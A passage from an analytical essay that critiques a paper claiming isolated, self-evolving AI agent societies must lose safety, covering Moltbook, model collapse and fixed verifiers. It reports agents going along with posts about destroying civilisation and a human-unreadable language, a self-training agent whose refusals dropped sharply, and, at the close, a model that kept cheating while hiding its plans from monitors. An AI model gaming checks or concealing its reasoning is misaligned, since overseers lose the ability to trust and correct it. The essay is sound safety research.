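Model A does harm no more often than the ideal, but by this measure it is less safe than Model B, which does harm half the time. Model A scores worse because it almost never gives one of the two good replies. The measure combines harm with loss of variety, so divergence can rise without a system becoming more harmful.

### What the proof shows

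The argument goes as follows:

1. In each round, the agents produce N texts, perhaps after some selection of their own, and then train only on those texts.
2. Isolation means that the system's next state depends on its current state and on chance, with no further influence from π*. Whatever the system knows about human values, it knew at the start.
3. By a standard result called the data processing inequality, the system's information about π* can't grow from one round to the next.
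4. Rare texts often go missing. If a kind of reply makes up one in 10,000 texts, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.
5. Wang and colleagues assume that if a sample contains neither a kind of text nor anything similar, the probability of that kind falls on average by a fixed proportion, give or take an error term.
6. So if an important kind of safe text becomes rare enough, it tends to disappear. Its probability moves either to harmful texts or to other safe ones, and the divergence grows.

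The result about information is sound, but it shows only that an isolated system can't gain information about human values. Such a system can't correct a mistake about those values that it started with, or find out what people think about a new question. The result doesn't show that the system will forget what it already knows.

Information is also different from safety. A model that always did the opposite of what people want would need excellent information about what they want. And a model can become safer without any new information. Suppose it gives a safe reply 70% of the time and a harmful one 30% of the time, and selects texts for training in proportion to how common each reply already is. After one round the safe reply has a share of 84%, and after two rounds 97%. Wang and colleagues allow this kind of selection. (If the safe reply had started at 30%, the same method would have nearly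 eliminated it.)

The argument relies on the assumption about missing texts to get from "can't gain" to "must lose". The assumption is plausible, since networks do forget skills they don't practise, and training on reasoning alone made models less safe in the *Safety Tax* experiments. But the paper sets no limit on the error term, which could cancel the loss. The theorem also starts from a stage at which some important safe texts have already become very rare, and the proof doesn't show that every system reaches that stage.

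The abstract calls a safe, isolated and self-evolving society "impossible", while the formal corollary states only that isolated self-evolution "typically" degrades safety. The paper also appeals to the second law of thermodynamics, but no step of the proof uses it.

### Experiments on closed systems

Wang and colleagues ran two small agent societies for 20 rounds, both based on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In the first, one agent wrote questions, another answered them, and both learned from the results by reinforcement learning. In the second, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a shared memory. After each round, the researchers attacked the models with 50 harmful requests and tested their truthfulness on 817 questions.

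Attacks succeeded more often as the rounds went on, and truthfulness fell in both societies. With reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness of the replies rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. The society with a memory resisted attacks for longer but lost truthfulness faster.

A score of 3.6 means the models were already giving harmful replies under attack at the start. The study also has no control group that trained for as long on text written by people, so it can't show that isolation caused the decline. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) shows why such a control matters. After another Qwen model was trained on posts from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, its score on the same truthfulness test fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. But the same amount of training on an equal number of Reddit posts lowered it to 21.4%, and with lighter training, the Reddit posts did slightly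 more damage than the Moltbook posts.

There is stronger evidence that self-training can harm safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that had trained on tasks they made up themselves, and found that all of them had become less safe. They also studied a coding agent that saved notes on useful strategies while repairing software. After three rounds, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

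The agent's parameters hadn't changed, so deleting its notes would restore the version that refused 99.4% of the requests. The agent with notes behaved worse without having lost any information about human values, which is a real danger but not the one the proof describes.

### Was Moltbook isolated?

Wang and colleagues take most of their examples from Moltbook, a forum that opened in late January 2026 and where only AI agents could post. They call it a closed system. In these examples, agents joined an invented religion called Crustafarianism, added details to a plan for destroying civilisation, and worked on a language that people couldn't read. Others applauded an account named WinWard that urged machines to break their shackles.

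Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, studied the forum in the same month and concluded that people had driven most of the viral episodes. The software behind the agents normally wakes them at regular intervals of four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting the agent. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap, and counted the account as autonomous if the result was below 0.5 and as human-influenced if it was above 1. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this test, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

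None of the six viral episodes began with a clearly autonomous agent. The account that started Crustafarianism posted irregularly. Four accounts, including WinWard, wrote 32% of all comments. They posted almost all of these on a single day, often within seconds of one another, which suggests a bot farm. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06% after a security failure closed the forum for 44 hours and people had to reconnect their agents.

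Timing is imperfect evidence, though. Li had no accounts known to be autonomous to check the method against. In the first version of the study, Li found that irregular accounts also posted more promotional material and more often had throwaway owners. In a second version five days later, with more data, Li found no significant link between timing and either sign. The paper also describes the shutdown in two incompatible ways. In one, autonomous agents came back late because their owners had to reconnect them, and in the other they came back early because nobody had to reconnect them.

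Even without the timing evidence, Moltbook was clearly not isolated from human input. Li reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind its supposed 1.5 million agents, and that a flaw let people post as any agent. The forum's instructions also suggested topics to post about.

Moltbook doesn't seem to have evolved much. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that taking part in the forum hardly changed the agents, and that feedback from others didn't improve their posts. Moltbook can't test the trilemma because it was neither isolated nor clearly self-evolving, but it does show that agents can go along with alarming posts.

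### Model collapse

Researchers have much more thoroughly tested an older claim, that models degenerate if developers train them indiscriminately on AI-generated text. As such text spreads across the web, new models will train on the output of older ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) argued that these models first forget rare things, and that eventually their output hardly resembles the original data.

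The simplest version of the proof uses the same sampling effect as the trilemma. A model learns the exact frequency of each text in its training sample, then generates a new sample of the same size to train its successor. A text missing from one sample can never come back, so after enough rounds only one text is left. The chance that a particular text is the one left equals its share of the original distribution.

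If 99% of the model's output was safe at first, the text that survives collapse has a 99% chance of being safe. Collapse destroys variety without making harmful text more likely to survive than safe text. But Wang and colleagues' measure of divergence becomes infinite even if the surviving text is harmless.

Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model only on the output of the one before it. The later models got worse at predicting real text. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

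Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if new data join the old instead of replacing them. They analysed linear regression, a simple method of fitting a formula to data. If each round's data replace the last, the error after n rounds is n times the error after the first. If the data accumulate, it is only

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times as large, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the original with replacement and 1.63 times with accumulation. The reason is that round n supplies only 1/n of the accumulated data, so its noise adds only 1/n² to the squared error.

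Experiments with language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters gave similar results. Their error on unseen text rose when data were replaced, but stayed level or fell when data accumulated. The original data, children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were also synthetic. Models trained on equally large datasets made up entirely of new synthetic text still got worse, though more slowly, so having more data wasn't enough to prevent the decline. Image generators got slowly worse even when data accumulated.

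The two studies are compatible because they make different assumptions about what developers do with old data. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. Two teams disagreed about whether the same graph, in which the error doubled and then levelled off, showed collapse. The paper concluded that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic conditions, such as deleting all earlier data after every round. It still described the loss of rare data as a serious concern, partly because that loss could hurt minorities.

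Research from 2026 is mostly about when model collapse happens. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), earlier work shows that it depends on how good the first model is, how much real data developers keep, and how the size of the training sample changes. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. In its analysis, a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if that other model has stable sources. But *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows that choosing synthetic data by narrow local criteria can speed up the loss of variety.

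### Can a fixed check keep an isolated system safe?

The results on accumulation suggest that a system could get around the trilemma by also training on an archive of old data. The archive adds no new human input, so the system would still be isolated by Wang and colleagues' definition. Their proof covers only agents that train on the latest texts, so it doesn't apply to such a system.

Similarly, no information about human values is lost while a saved copy of the original model stays in the system. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest comparing the agents with the original model at intervals and undoing changes that go too far. This needs no further human input, so if it works, an isolated system can stay close to its original level of safety. How much the system could still learn under that limit is an open question.

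A system that checked its output against the rules of chess or with a proof-checking program would also be isolated in this sense, because neither check depends on human values. Agents could keep improving at chess or mathematics for a long time with such checks. But an agent can find correct proofs and still stop refusing harmful requests. Some of the models that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe after training on programming tasks, where running the code can show whether an answer is right. However, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that training with automatically checked answers improved reasoning without reducing safety.

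A frozen set of safety examples contains information about human values, and Wang and colleagues count even a filter with fixed, hard-coded rules as outside help. But once the filter is installed, it provides no more new information from people than the original model's parameters do. If the filter is part of the system, the system is isolated and the proof doesn't show that its safety must fall. If the filter counts as outside help, the trilemma applies only to systems without any lasting safeguard, which few people would want to build.

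Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied how well a fixed verifier works over many rounds of training. In each round, a model generates data, the verifier accepts or rejects each item, and the model trains on the accepted items. They started with an image generator trained on 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds with a verifier, its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on 60,000 real ones. Without a verifier, its digits degraded badly.

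For linear regression, they also proved that the model ends up at the verifier's best estimate, however strict the verifier is. If that estimate is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. If safety training works similarly, a frozen check would stop agents from drifting indefinitely, but the agents would end up with the mistakes of the people who wrote the check.

Agents may also meet situations that the examples don't cover, or learn to pass the check without being safe, as the OpenAI model did when it kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans. People would have to watch what the agents do to find and correct such errors, and the system would then no longer be isolated.
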